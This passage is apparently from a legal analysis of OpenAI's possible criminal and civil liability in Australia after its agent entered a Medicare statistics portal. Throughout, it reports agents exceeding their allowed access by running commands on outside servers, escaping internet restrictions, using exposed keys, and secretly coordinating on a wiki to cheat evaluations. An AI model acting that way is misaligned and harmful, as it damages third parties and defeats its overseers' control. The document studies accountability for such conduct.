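OpenAI's purpose makes little difference to whether its access was unauthorised. Under section 476.2, access that a person is entitled to cause does not become unauthorised merely because the person has an ulterior purpose. A company could therefore download the portal's public tables to train a commercial model without committing this offence, even if Services Australia had published them for researchers. But a harmless purpose does not create an entitlement, so the innocent practice question about skin medicines gave OpenAI no right to read the server's settings.

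The section also treats some people as entitled, such as those acting under a warrant or complying with certain official notices. None of these exceptions appears to apply to OpenAI, and the published facts satisfy this element.

OpenAI's admission that its models were "not authorised to" act as they did is useful evidence but not essential, because someone from Services Australia could testify that OpenAI had no permission.

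### Whether OpenAI caused the access

The agent sent the commands, but section 478.1 applies to anyone who causes access. Under section 476.2(3), a person causes access if their conduct "substantially contributes" to it. The definitions also cover access caused indirectly by a computer's operation.

OpenAI was the agent's developer, deployer and user, and the entry on 19 June would not have happened without its actions in those roles. The Code does not set a threshold for a substantial contribution, but OpenAI's would be hard to describe as minor.

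A person can contribute substantially to something without being its only or last cause, so it does not matter that the flaw in the portal and the particular steps the model took also contributed. But there must be some lower limit on what counts as a substantial contribution. The telecommunications company that carried the agent's traffic was also necessary to the entry, and nobody would sensibly charge it. It carried this traffic as it carries everyone's, whereas OpenAI decided what the agent was for and what it could reach.

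OpenAI might argue that the agent's unexpected behaviour broke the causal connection between starting the run and the entry. In some criminal cases, a free and deliberate act by another person relieves the defendant of responsibility for what follows. The agent is not a person, so OpenAI would have to argue that software can have the same effect. That argument would be hard to reconcile with the words "substantially contributes".

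The defence in section 10.1, in the general part of the Code, is not available for offences under sections 478.1 and 477.2. According to the text on the Federal Register of Legislation, it can excuse a defendant when "a non-human act or event" beyond the defendant's control brings about part of an offence. But it applies only to offences with an element of strict or absolute liability, meaning one for which the prosecutor need not prove fault, and neither section has such an element. Even if the defence were available, it would also require that the defendant could not have guarded against the event by reasonable means, and OpenAI could have kept the agent off the live internet.

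The word "cause" also avoids a problem with section 11.3 of the Code, on commission by proxy. That section makes a person guilty of an offence carried out through someone else, even someone innocent, but it requires the conduct of "another person". Like the rule on accomplices, it therefore does not cover an AI agent.

OpenAI told Information Age that its models had taken "actions we did not intend". That is a denial of fault and does not affect causation. A driver who looks away from the road causes the resulting crash without intending it. A court that also let the lack of intention decide causation would count the same point twice in OpenAI's favour.

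Causation is therefore very probably met for the company, but it is less certain for individuals. An engineer who gave the agent internet access and started the run contributed a great deal, but someone who wrote one question for a large collection months earlier, with no say in how the company would use it, may not have contributed substantially.

### The test file and section 477.2

Section 477.2 covers any data held in a computer, so the prosecutor would not have to prove that the data was restricted. To commit the offence, a person must cause an unauthorised modification of data, know that it is unauthorised, and be reckless about whether it impairs access to data or the data's reliability, security or operation. Sparke Helmore's summary of the section mentions only the unauthorised modification, which makes the offence look much wider than it is.

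The physical element is met because the agent added a file without Services Australia's permission, and OpenAI caused the addition in the same way that it caused the access. The number of files does not affect this element.

Nobody has reported that the file impaired anything, but section 477.2(3) allows a conviction without actual impairment. The prosecutor would have difficulty proving recklessness, which requires that somebody whose state of mind counts as OpenAI's was aware of a substantial risk that a modification would impair data.

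A small test file would not usually impair anything. It could use up the last space on a disk, replace an existing file with the same name, or disrupt a program that processes everything in a folder, but there is no evidence that any of these happened here or was likely to.

The file would be a more serious matter if it contained instructions that the server would later carry out for an outsider. That would make the server less secure by creating a new way in, and calling it a test file would not help OpenAI. The company's email suggests that the file was more limited than that. The agent created it and read it back, as a program would to check whether it could write to the server, and OpenAI found no sign of continuing access. Services Australia had to repair the weakness that let the agent in and strengthen the system, but that weakness already existed, so it would have had to do this even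 if the agent had written nothing.

Investigators could test OpenAI's description by examining the file's contents and location. If the file was as harmless as the company has said, section 477.2 is a weak charge, because it would be difficult to prove that anybody was aware of a substantial risk when there was hardly any. The prosecutor would have a better argument based on the risk of the whole run, not just the file. Someone who knew that such agents could take over outside servers might also have known that an agent with that much control could damage data. No evidence about the risk of the whole run is public.

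Prosecutors can charge both offences over a single course of hacking. In *CDPP v TK* (2018), heard in the Children's Court of Victoria, the accused pleaded guilty to charges under both sections after gaining unauthorised access to a large American corporation's network. The plea makes the case less useful as a guide to the offences' limits, because the accused did not contest their elements.

### Why section 477.1 and the other offences fit poorly

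Section 477.1 covers computer access or modification that a person knows is unauthorised and intends to use to commit, or help commit, a "serious offence", which means one punishable by at least five years in prison. The 2001 description of the bill gave the example of someone who hacks into a bank's computer to get credit card details and use them to obtain money.

There was nothing like that at the portal. The agent was looking for a figure on government spending, and finding such a figure is not a crime. A prosecutor could not use section 478.1 as the intended serious offence, because its maximum penalty is too low. Section 477.2 carries a high enough penalty, so in theory the prosecutor could allege that OpenAI caused the entry in order to make a damaging modification. But the prosecutor would have to prove that OpenAI intended to commit that second offence, and recklessness about what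 an agent might do is not enough. Section 477.1 is therefore a poor fit because of the intention it requires, although its physical elements are easy to establish, even easier than those of section 478.1, since the data need not be restricted.

The remaining four offences fit the reported facts no better. Section 477.3 concerns interference with electronic communications, such as flooding a server with messages until it stops responding, and nobody has reported that the portal went down. Section 478.2 requires an intention to impair data on a disk or similar device. Sections 478.3 and 478.4 cover possessing, supplying or obtaining data with the intention that someone use it for one of the more serious computer offences. They could matter if the agent retrieved credentials, as OpenAI later said it did, because a stolen password is an obvious example of such data. But someone must also have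 intended the credentials to be used in one of those offences, and there is no public evidence of that.

### The failed approach to the Institute of Health and Welfare

The agent failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Section 478.1 requires actual access or modification, so the only realistic charge is an attempt under section 11.1.

The agent's failure to get in at the Institute is good evidence that an access control system restricted the data there. That makes this element of the offence easier to prove than at the portal, where it is uncertain whether such a system restricted the data.

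The rest of the charge is much harder to prove. The defendant's conduct must be "more than merely preparatory", and the defendant must have intention or knowledge for every physical element of the offence. The Attorney-General's Department's *11.1 Attempt*, part of a guide to the Code for practitioners, explains that recklessness is not enough for an attempt even when it would be enough for the completed offence. If OpenAI had reached the Institute's data, awareness of a substantial risk that the data was restricted would probably have satisfied the restricted-data element of section 478.1. For an attempt, someone at OpenAI must have believed that the data was restricted and that the company had no right to it, and still meant the agent to get it.

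An engineer would not have that intention just by thinking the agent might try to break into something, or by hoping it would find the answer and not much caring how. The prosecutor would need to show something closer to an instruction, or a decision to let the agent continue after learning what it was trying to do.

Whether OpenAI's conduct was more than preparation depends on the same evidence. A human hacker who repeatedly tested an organisation's access controls would have gone well beyond preparation, but the court has to look at what OpenAI did, and its staff started a practice run. If they started it to get into the Institute's restricted data, they had already done everything they needed to, and a court could easily find an attempt. If they expected the agent to read public web pages, they were not attempting the offence. The guide supports this approach, citing authority that a court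 should judge how far the defendant had gone on the facts as the defendant saw them.

A prosecutor unsure of proving the restricted data element at the portal might also consider charging the entry there as an attempt. The Code allows a conviction for attempt even if the completed offence was impossible. The guide's example is a person who brings oregano into Australia believing it is cannabis. A human hacker who wrongly believed that the portal's files were behind an access control might likewise be guilty of attempting to access restricted data, though a defence lawyer could argue that the restriction is one of the offence's built-in limits, which also apply to attempts. Either way, an attempt charge would not save a case against OpenAI. It would avoid a dispute about the server, but the prosecutor would have to prove more about what OpenAI's people believed and wanted, where the evidence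 is weakest.

### The elements and the evidence

The results below apply to OpenAI as a company and use only facts published by OpenAI and the government. All the fault elements are undecided, even those with no evidence so far, because OpenAI's internal records could change the answer.

| Offence | Element | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 478.1, restricted data | Access to data | OpenAI's email, in Information Age: the agent read program files and settings and obtained a list of files | Met |
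| | Access was unauthorised | Visitors could request reports; no sign of permission to run commands | Met |
| | Data was restricted | The agent needed a flaw to read non-public files, but no account or password; server configuration not public | Undecided |
| | OpenAI caused the access | It trained the model, connected the agent to the internet and ran it | Met |
| | Fault: intention to cause the access | OpenAI denies it; internal records not public | Undecided |
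| | Fault: knowledge that the access was unauthorised | No public evidence of what staff knew in June | Undecided |
| | Fault: recklessness about whether the data was restricted | No public evidence of what staff knew in June | Undecided |
| Section 477.2, impairment | Unauthorised modification of data, caused by OpenAI | The agent created at least one file on the server | Met |
| | Fault: knowledge that the modification was unauthorised | No public evidence | Undecided |
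| | Fault: recklessness about impairment | File reportedly small; no reported damage, though the offence does not require any | Undecided |
| Section 477.1, serious offence | Unauthorised access or modification, caused by OpenAI | Same as above | Met |
| | Fault: knowledge that it was unauthorised | No public evidence | Undecided |
| | Fault: intention to commit a serious offence | None public; the task was to find a spending figure | Undecided |
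| Section 11.1, attempt at the Institute | Conduct more than merely preparatory | The agent tried to pass access controls; staff are known only to have started a practice run | Undecided |
| | Fault: intention or knowledge for every physical element | No public evidence that anyone wanted the agent to reach restricted data | Undecided |

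## Proving what a company intended or knew

The case against OpenAI lacks proof of fault. Under section 478.1, a prosecutor would have to prove that the company intended to cause the access and knew that it was unauthorised, and probably also that it was reckless about whether the data was restricted. That normally means proving that someone who worked for OpenAI had the required state of mind, and then showing that the law treats it as the company's own. The prosecution could fail at either step.

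### Intention, knowledge and recklessness in the Code

Sections 5.2 to 5.4 of the Code define intention, knowledge and recklessness. Under section 5.2, people intend conduct if they mean to engage in it, and intend a circumstance if they believe it exists or will exist. They intend a result if they mean to bring it about or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events".

Because of those last words, a prosecutor would not have to prove that anybody at OpenAI wanted a break-in. In the textbook example, someone puts a bomb on an aircraft to collect insurance on the cargo. The bomber may not want the crew to die, but knows that they will and therefore intends their deaths. Similarly, a researcher who knew that the agent would break into a server once its search failed would have intended the access, even if the researcher cared only about the answer. But the word "will" requires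 more than awareness of a risk, so a researcher who only thought the agent might break in would not have intended it.

Knowledge under section 5.3 requires actual awareness. It is not enough that a sensible person would have realised the truth, or that the accused failed to look. In *Pereira v DPP* (1988), the High Court accepted that a jury may infer actual knowledge from suspicious circumstances and a failure to ask questions, but it did not treat that failure as a substitute for knowledge. A decision to leave monitoring off would help the prosecutor a great deal if OpenAI's staff made it because they feared what monitoring would show, but much less if they made it to save time or computing power.

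Under section 5.4, a person is reckless if they are aware of a substantial risk and taking it is unjustifiable in the circumstances they know of. Whether the risk was unjustifiable is a question of fact, so a jury could weigh the value of the research against the danger to other people's computers. The Attorney-General's Department's *5.6 Offences that do not specify fault elements* notes that a prosecutor can also establish recklessness by proving intention or knowledge. Proving recklessness does not establish intention or knowledge, and section 478.1 requires both.

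A prosecutor might describe the intention more broadly to make it easier to prove. OpenAI certainly meant its agent to read data on other people's websites, because that was the exercise. But the prosecutor must also prove that the company knew the access was unauthorised, and ordinary visits to public pages are authorised. That would still require proof that someone knew the agent would go beyond such visits.

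### Whose conduct counts as OpenAI's

Part 2.5 of the Code adapts these rules to companies. Section 12.1, which the University of Nottingham's *Criminal responsibility of legal persons* reproduces, applies the Code to companies as it does to individuals, with the necessary changes. Under section 12.2, a company is responsible for a physical element committed by its "employee, agent or officer" within the actual or apparent scope of their employment or authority.

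This part is met because training the model, connecting it to the internet and starting the run were ordinary work for OpenAI's research staff, and those acts caused the access.

A court would probably reject an argument that the word "agent" in section 12.2 includes the AI agent and makes its own acts count as the company's too. The word appears between "employee" and "officer", which both refer to people, and in law an agent is a legal person. The Attorney-General's Department explains in *12.2 Physical elements* that for most offences a company can engage in conduct only through a human agent.

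Winning that argument would gain the prosecutor very little, because section 12.2 attributes physical elements, which the prosecutor can already establish through the staff. The argument would also start a dispute about whether the software had acted within its authority, and OpenAI has said publicly that it had not authorised what the agent did.

Section 11.3, on commission by proxy, looks more promising at first because it covers people who use others as instruments. *11.3 Innocent agency*, from the Attorney-General's Department, uses the section's older heading and illustrates the section with the nineteenth-century English case of *Michael*. A mother gave her baby's nurse a vial of poison, said it was medicine and asked the nurse to give it to the baby. The mother had the guilty mind that the nurse lacked.

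Section 11.3 does not cover software, and whoever uses the instrument must also have the required fault for every physical element of the offence. The mother in *Michael* knew that the vial contained poison. A prosecutor would have to show that someone at OpenAI had a similar understanding of what the agent would do, so relying on section 11.3 would require the same missing evidence.

### How a company acquires a guilty mind

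Section 12.3 attributes intention, knowledge or recklessness to a company that "expressly, tacitly or impliedly authorised or permitted the commission of the offence". A prosecutor can prove this through the board of directors, a senior manager or the company's culture.

Under the Attorney-General's Department's *12.3 Fault elements other than negligence*, permitting an offence means giving somebody permission to commit it. Simply failing to stop the offence does not seem to qualify, although in everyday speech OpenAI permitted the break-in by failing to prevent it.

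To use the board route, the prosecutor would have to show that the directors themselves acted with the required fault or authorised the offence. Nobody has published evidence that OpenAI's directors knew about this run before the entry, or that they approved of agents entering restricted systems.

The next route depends on a "high managerial agent", meaning an employee, agent or officer with enough responsibility that their conduct may fairly be taken to represent company policy. The older common law drew a similar line in *Tesco v Nattrass*, an English case about a shop that charged more for washing powder than its poster advertised. The House of Lords held that the branch manager's failure was not the company's own. At OpenAI, the head of a research division might qualify, especially if they could decide which models ran with live internet access, but an engineer who loaded a set of questions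 almost certainly would not.

Even if the prosecutor proved that a senior manager was at fault, OpenAI could avoid liability by proving that it had used due diligence to prevent the conduct or the permission for it. Its admission that the model ran without the full set of safeguards would make this defence difficult. But the prosecutor would have to prove the manager's fault first, and section 12.3(5) makes that harder because a manager's recklessness is not enough when an offence requires intention or knowledge. A manager who thought that agents might well get into somebody's server, and carried on, would be reckless about whether the data was restricted, but this would not establish either of the other two fault elements in section 478.1.

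### Corporate culture

A prosecutor can also rely on a company's culture, meaning an attitude, policy, rule, course of conduct or practice that exists across the company or in one part of it. The prosecutor must prove either that the culture encouraged, tolerated or led to breaches of the relevant provision, or that the company failed to create and maintain a culture that required compliance with it. According to the Attorney-General's Department, the fault of even a junior employee can then become the company's.

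OpenAI's written policies would not settle the matter, because a court may also consider whether a senior manager had authorised similar offences before, and whether the employee who committed the offence reasonably expected such a manager to approve. A prosecutor would therefore want to know what researchers did when an agent got past a barrier. If they routinely let the run continue because they believed their managers wanted results, that practice could outweigh a policy against unauthorised access. But the practice would have to concern unlawful access to computers, not just general haste or a high tolerance for failed experiments.

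A more basic disagreement is whether anyone at the company must have had a guilty mind. The legal scholar Eric Colvin has argued that a company can be at fault because of its culture, even when no individual is at fault. If Colvin is right, a prosecutor could focus on how OpenAI ran its research instead of looking for a guilty researcher.

The department disagrees. It gives the example of a construction company with poor safety standards, whose crane driver breaches those standards and kills another worker. The company could be guilty of manslaughter, which can rest on negligence. The department argues that to convict the company of murder, a prosecutor would have to show that the driver had the state of mind for murder, because otherwise nothing would distinguish the two crimes. A prosecutor would have a harder case against OpenAI than against the construction company, because the "driver"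 was a program and could not have the required state of mind.

The department's reading is the stronger one. Section 12.3(1) refers to permitting "the commission of the offence", which suggests that somebody committed it. The culture provisions also still have a purpose on this reading, because they attribute to the company the fault of junior staff whom the *Tesco* rule would ignore. The guide does not bind judges, though *Commonwealth offences*, the Judicial Commission of NSW's manual for the courts, recommends it as further reading. Prosecutors have seldom relied on the culture provisions, so there is little case law to settle the point. When the government commissioned the review that led to the report by the ALRC (2020), Australia's law reform commission, it referred to the complexity of Part 2.5 and its challenges as a way of attributing responsibility.

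### Why negligence does not fill the gap

Section 12.4 makes negligence easier to prove. The law firm Allens' *What kind of individual wrongdoing could cause a corporation to be held criminally liable?* (2022) explains that a court can combine the conduct of any number of employees, agents or officers. Failure to supervise them adequately, or to provide adequate systems for getting information to the people who need it, can be evidence of negligence.

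What is known about OpenAI closely fits the second kind of evidence. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), posted on 26 August, says that an internal team had seen agents obtain disallowed internet access in late May. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the improvised message board that those agents had been using, or understand its significance. A prosecutor could cite this as a clear example of information failing to reach the right people.

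However, none of the seven computer offences has negligence as a fault element, so section 12.4 does not help prove any of them. Section 12.3 has no equivalent rule for adding together what different employees knew. Suppose one researcher knew the model tended to exploit security flaws, and another knew only that it would have live internet access. Together they knew enough to predict a break-in, but neither could have predicted it alone. A court could treat their combined conduct as negligent, but on the department's reading of section 12.3, it could not combine what they knew and attribute it to the company.

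### What OpenAI knew before 18 June

Fault has to exist when the accused acts, so in this prosecution anything OpenAI learned after the agent's run ended on 18 June, California time, could not count. If someone noticed the entry during the run and let it continue, that person's knowledge could count from that moment.

Most of the earlier evidence concerns different agents. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* summarises the technical report that OpenAI released with its August post. The report covers agents that were supposed to have no internet access and that misused Artifactory, an internal service for downloading software packages. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports an alert in late June.

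Independent researchers found a second set of incidents involving agents with access to the web. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents spent roughly two months using DseWiki, a little-used site for programmers, to swap tips for cheating on evaluations. The technology site tbreak gives the date on which OpenAI addresses visited the wiki. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) describes edits to a chemistry wiki and other activity that researchers attributed to OpenAI's agents.

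| Date in 2026 | Event | Known awareness at OpenAI at the time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent tries to fetch files through Artifactory and leaves a file there | None reported | CyberScoop |
| 12–13 May | Agents begin leaving notes for one another in Artifactory | None reported on those days | CyberScoop |
| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet through a flaw in Artifactory | See next row | OpenAI |
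| Late May | Message-board activity and disallowed internet access continue | An internal team observes both | OpenAI |
| May to July | Agents make close to 30 edits to a chemistry wiki | None reported | Nolan |
| 18 June | An agent enters the Medicare portal | None reported | Information Age |
| 21 June | OpenAI internet addresses visit DseWiki, and agent activity there drops | Possibly staff | tbreak |
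| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags suspicious activity | On-call staff decide not to stop the evaluation | Axios |

The late-May observation is the most useful evidence for a prosecutor, because OpenAI itself says that a team saw agents getting around a restriction on internet access more than two weeks before the entry. But the restriction and the flawed service both belonged to OpenAI, and nobody has reported that the team saw an agent break into an outsider's server. It is also unclear whether anyone on that team had a say in the run that reached the portal.

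The DseWiki activity could matter more, since the agents involved were working on the open web. It lasted two months and ended in late June, so it would have begun in about April. However, Nolan reports that OpenAI did not say what it had known or when. The researchers took visits from OpenAI addresses as a sign that staff had found out, but those visits came three days after the portal entry. Reuters reported that the researchers found the activity only in late August. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks, which does not establish that they knew in June.

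Some of these agents worked on a task very similar to the Australian one. Nolan reported that they exchanged more than 100 messages to coordinate their work on a question about cancer statistics in Iowa. Others searched the web for exposed access keys and used them to get data from an FBI crime statistics site. If OpenAI's staff had seen before 18 June that agents were collecting other people's keys to answer statistical questions, they would have had a specific warning about the risk to the portal. The reports do not say that staff had seen this by then.

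There is much less evidence from March. One DseWiki account was called OAIResearchMar26, which may refer to March 2026 but does not prove that an agent was active then. In a footnote, Allens (2026) mentions that researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba reported in March that an experimental agent called ROME had diverted computing resources during training. A prosecutor could use this to show that AI developers had reason to expect such behaviour, but it does not prove what anyone at OpenAI expected.

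What a company learns after an incident does not prove what it knew or intended at the time. Someone who lends a friend a car in June and learns in August that the friend used it in a robbery did not know about the robbery in June. OpenAI's internal record of the portal incident, made by 12 August, is evidence that the entry happened but not that anyone intended it. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that Jason Kwon described new precautions to the parliamentary inquiry in October. The same is true of those precautions, since a company may improve its safeguards because it has just discovered that it needs them.

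Comments made after the event need similar caution. *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* (Toner, 2026), written in July, is by a former OpenAI director who had come to see such an incident as inevitable. It supports an argument that informed people could foresee the danger, but Helen Toner had left the board long before the June run and could not testify about what its managers were thinking.

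Later conduct can still be evidence of an earlier attitude. The decision to let a flagged evaluation continue came on 27 June, only nine days after the portal entry. If investigators found that the same team had always handled alerts this way, a court might infer that the practice already existed on 18 June. The prosecutor would then have evidence of corporate culture, but still no evidence that anyone knew an agent was going to enter a government server.

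### The prosecution case and OpenAI's reply

The prosecution's best case would rest on OpenAI's own choices. The company trained models to keep working when they met obstacles, gave one of them live internet access, ran it without full safeguards and set it a question it struggled to answer. By then, an internal team had seen other agents reach the internet by a route OpenAI had not approved. A prosecutor would argue that people who knew all this also knew the breach was going to happen.

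OpenAI's description of its training would help a prosecutor. CyberScoop quotes the company's report as saying that the main model in the July intrusion was "trained to be highly persistent and diligent in its work". OpenAI also found that cheating became more frequent during a training run that contributed to that model, and that the training then reinforced it. But the company has not said that the same model entered the portal, and it discovered the increase in cheating in a review after July. The prosecutor would have to connect the training to the portal agent and show that somebody understood the training's effect in time.

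The number of runs could support a more ambitious argument, since OpenAI's later review covered billions of them. If staff had known, to use invented figures, that one run in 100 million ended in a break-in, they would have expected about 20 break-ins in two billion runs and could have been almost certain of at least one. They could not have known that the portal would be a target, but a person can intend to hit someone without choosing the victim, as when firing into a packed crowd.

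This argument fits the words "in the ordinary course of events" well and would worry any company that runs agents on a very large scale, but it has two weaknesses. Section 478.1 requires an intention to cause "the access", which a defence lawyer would say means this particular access, not just any break-in. More importantly, staff must have known the rate, or at least that the number of runs made a break-in practically certain. There is no public evidence that anyone at OpenAI had made that calculation by June.

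OpenAI's main reply would be that its staff knew a model might cheat on a test, but not that it would run commands on a government server. Developers have known for years that models find unintended ways to score well, a problem called reward hacking. In its August post, OpenAI said that most examples are simple shortcuts, such as finding an answer on a public website.

The company could add that the late-May incidents had occurred inside its own systems, and that it had not understood their importance. OpenAI has already said something close to this in its report, which Axios quotes as saying that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have led to a faster response. That admission is damaging in a civil case because it suggests that OpenAI missed warnings, but it helps the defence in a criminal case because people who missed a warning were not aware of what it meant.

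Another possible defence is that the portal appeared to allow the access. *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026) reported that archived versions of the site's code directed its statistics service to an address that required no login. If the agent only followed that direction, even an engineer watching it live might have thought the access was allowed. But the article appeared before OpenAI's email to Services Australia became widely known. In that email, OpenAI said the model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions. The archived code may explain how the agent reached the interface, but not why it could run commands there.

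People decided to train the agent, connect it to the internet and start it. Those decisions make one claim in the Lowy Institute's *Hostile acts without intent* too broad for this case. In it, Cory Alpert, a researcher at the University of Melbourne, argued that a hostile act by an AI may now be "divorced from a corresponding human decision". OpenAI does not need to go that far, because the prosecutor has to prove something more specific than those decisions. On the public evidence, the defence has the stronger argument. The known facts come close to supporting recklessness at most, and section 478.1 requires more. All three fault elements remain undecided because the decisive records are not public.

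### How courts have found a state of mind behind automated systems

Civil courts have already had to decide what a company knew when a program acted for it. The leading example is *Quoine v B2C2*, which the Singapore Court of Appeal decided in 2020. B2C2 used a program to trade on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2017, an oversight by Quoine left the exchange without its usual prices. The exchange then automatically bought the cryptocurrency ether for some customers, and B2C2's program sold it to them at about 250 times the market price.

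Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the contracts were void because its customers had made a mistake that B2C2 knew about. No one at B2C2 had known about the trades as they happened, so the court looked at the programmer who had written the software. The majority asked what the programmer had known or believed between writing the program and the time it made the contracts. The programmer had included the extreme price as a fallback in case market data ran out, without expecting to profit from other people's mistakes. The majority therefore rejected Quoine's defence of mistake. One of the five judges, Jonathan Mance, dissented and would have given more weight to what a reasonable trader would have thought on discovering such trades.

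Under the majority's approach, an Australian court would look to the people who trained the agent, wrote its instructions and chose its settings. The court could also consider what they learned between the start of training and the entry on 18 June. That could help a prosecutor if someone had noticed a dangerous tendency in May and kept training the model.

But B2C2's program was deterministic: it always gave the same output for the same input, and its programmer had chosen the price at which it sold. OpenAI's staff did not choose the steps by which their agent entered the portal, so their intentions explain much less of what it did. *Quoine* was also a contract case from another country. It does not bind Australian courts, and a judge would be reluctant to use it to relax the Criminal Code's requirements.

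Elise Bant, a law professor at the University of Western Australia, has proposed a way to establish what a company intended without finding one guilty person. Under Bant's theory, called systems intentionality, a company reveals its intentions through the systems it adopts and keeps using. If a bank's software regularly charges dead customers for advice, a court should be able to ask what that system is for and what it predictably does, even if no employee understood all of it. The theory addresses a problem in large companies, where work can be divided so that no individual is guilty.

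The High Court had a chance to consider these ideas in *Productivity Partners v ACCC* (2024). Productivity Partners ran Captain Cook College, whose students could pay for online courses with government loans. In 2015 the college removed two safeguards. It stopped calling new students to check that they wanted to enrol, and it stopped withdrawing inactive students before they incurred a debt. The Court unanimously upheld findings that the college had acted unconscionably. Some judges drew on the idea that a company's systems can reveal its state of mind, but the Court did not need to adopt Bant's theory as a general rule.

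Like OpenAI, Captain Cook College operated without safeguards that could have protected outsiders. But the two companies' systems were likely to produce different results. The college had introduced its checks because it knew about the risk of unsuitable enrolments, and it earned money when those enrolments increased. OpenAI's exercise was supposed to teach models to find public information, and a break-in did not obviously serve that purpose. The cases would be much more alike if OpenAI's scoring rewarded a correct answer however the agent had obtained it, and staff kept that scoring after seeing agents break rules to earn the reward.

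*Productivity Partners* was a civil case under consumer law. The Court held that an executive who knew the essential facts could be liable for taking part in the college's conduct, even without realising that it was unconscionable. Section 478.1 requires more, because knowledge that the access is unauthorised is an element of the offence.

A prosecutor could still try to bring Bant's theory within the Code. Under section 12.3(2), the means of proving authorisation or permission "include" the board, management and culture routes, so the list is not exhaustive. A training system could also be evidence of a "course of conduct or practice", which is part of the definition of corporate culture. Both arguments are plausible, but neither overcomes the department's objection that some person must first have had the required fault. A trial judge would probably hesitate to reject that objection in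 the first prosecution of its kind.

### The evidence that would decide the point

Nearly all of the decisive evidence is in OpenAI's hands, much of it presumably in the United States, and an Australian prosecutor would need a lawful way to get it. The most important records are these:

- The prompt, together with any standing instructions and the scoring rules. An order to use any means available would help the prosecutor, while an order to stay within public pages would help OpenAI. Writing about the July intrusion, the newsletter outsideshot argued that culpability belongs to whoever wrote the prompt. That overstates its legal importance, because a vague instruction may be careless without showing an intention to break in.
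- The logs of the run, including the agent's written reasoning and any alerts. In July, an OpenAI model described attacking an outside service as "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. If the portal agent wrote something similar, its words would not be OpenAI's knowledge unless a person read them in time. Investigators would therefore need to know who opened the logs, and when.
- Reports of earlier incidents, especially the late-May observations and anything about agents on outside websites. These would show whether staff had seen only agents evading OpenAI's own restrictions, or had also seen them entering other organisations' systems. The distribution lists matter as much as the reports, because a warning that never left one team could not have informed a manager in another.
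- Internal warnings and the replies to them. A researcher's message saying that an agent might someday attack a real server would be evidence of a risk. A message before 18 June saying that agents were already getting into outside servers, followed by a senior manager's instruction to continue with the same settings, would come much closer to proving both intention and knowledge.

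## Suing for negligence or another civil wrong

A civil suit would avoid most of the difficulty over fault, because a claimant in negligence does not have to prove that anybody at OpenAI intended the break-in or knew it would happen. The Commonwealth would have to prove that OpenAI owed it a duty of care, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm a particular person or class of people. It would also have to prove that OpenAI breached that duty and that the breach caused a loss the law compensates. Carelessness would probably be easier to prove than such a loss, because the agent made Services Australia spend time and money but injured nobody and, on the public evidence, broke nothing.

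Stone argues in Tech Policy Press that governments should not have to bear the cost of the cleanup. Officials had to check what the agent had done and bring in the Australian Signals Directorate. If an agency puts off other work to do that, Stone says, taxpayers may be paying for part of someone else's research. An organisation that chooses not to use AI agents can still have to deal with the work they create. Nobody could tell Stone how much staff time the incident had taken, whether the agency had needed outside help or what other work had waited.

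The argument is persuasive as a matter of fairness, but it does not describe Australian law, under which people often have to bear financial losses that someone else carelessly caused.

### Duty of care and purely financial loss

Pure economic loss is financial loss that does not follow from injury to a person or damage to property. Courts are reluctant to award compensation for it because it can spread without limit. For example, a careless driver who blocks a bridge may cost thousands of people a day's wages, which is more than any driver could pay.

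The Commonwealth would therefore try to show that the agent had damaged property. The server is property, but the files may not be, because Australian courts have generally not treated information as property. In an English criminal case, *R v Whiteley* (1991), a hacker had altered and deleted files on a university network. The Court of Appeal upheld convictions for damaging the disks, because the changes to their magnetic particles made them less useful to their owner. The case for damage at the portal is much weaker, because reading or copying a file does not change it and one small test file hardly makes a server less useful. Unless investigators find deleted or corrupted files, the Commonwealth's loss is probably purely economic.

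Plaintiffs can sometimes recover such losses. In *Caltex Oil v The Dredge "Willemstad"* (1976), a dredge broke an oil pipeline under Botany Bay in Sydney. A refinery owned the pipeline, but it supplied Caltex's terminal, so Caltex had to pay to move its oil another way. The High Court let Caltex recover that expense, largely because those responsible had the means of knowing that Caltex in particular would lose money if they hit the pipeline.

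*Perre v Apand* (1999) extended this reasoning to a group. Apand had supplied seed potatoes that brought a bacterial disease to a farm in South Australia. The Perre family's nearby potatoes stayed healthy, but Western Australia banned potatoes grown within 20 kilometres of an outbreak, so the family lost a valuable market. The High Court held that Apand owed them a duty. The judges gave different reasons, but later courts have repeatedly considered what the defendant knew about the risk, whether the group of possible claimants was limited, whether a duty would unreasonably restrict ordinary business, and whether the claimants were vulnerable, meaning unable to protect themselves.

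In *Brookfield Multiplex Ltd v Owners Corporation Strata Plan 61288* (2014), the owners corporation of an apartment complex sued the builder over the cost of hidden defects in the common property. The High Court of Australia rejected the claim because it found that the owners corporation was not vulnerable to this kind of loss, according to the law firm Hunt & Hunt. The developer and the buyers had signed contracts that gave them rights to have defects fixed, and they could have bargained for more.

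Services Australia could not have bargained with OpenAI, because it did not know the agent existed. OpenAI would reply that the agency could have protected itself by securing its portal. That is a fair point, but it seems a better reason to reduce the damages than to reject the claim. An agency that publishes statistics has to let strangers use its website, and it cannot guarantee that the software has no flaws.

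A greater obstacle is that OpenAI did not have Services Australia in mind. An agent with live internet access can reach millions of sites, so its possible victims far outnumber the potato growers within 20 kilometres of one farm. But each intrusion has one immediate victim, the organisation whose server the agent enters, and that organisation's cleanup costs have a natural limit. A court could recognise a duty to that organisation while refusing one to others, such as researchers who could not use the portal while it was offline. The duty would not restrict legitimate business much, since companies already have no right to enter other people's servers.

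The Commonwealth has a respectable argument in negligence, but whether it was owed a duty of care is undecided, because no known Australian decision deals with an AI agent that causes only financial loss. In its guide for businesses, Mallesons discussed negligence only for agents that could cause physical damage to property, injury or death.

### Whether OpenAI took reasonable care

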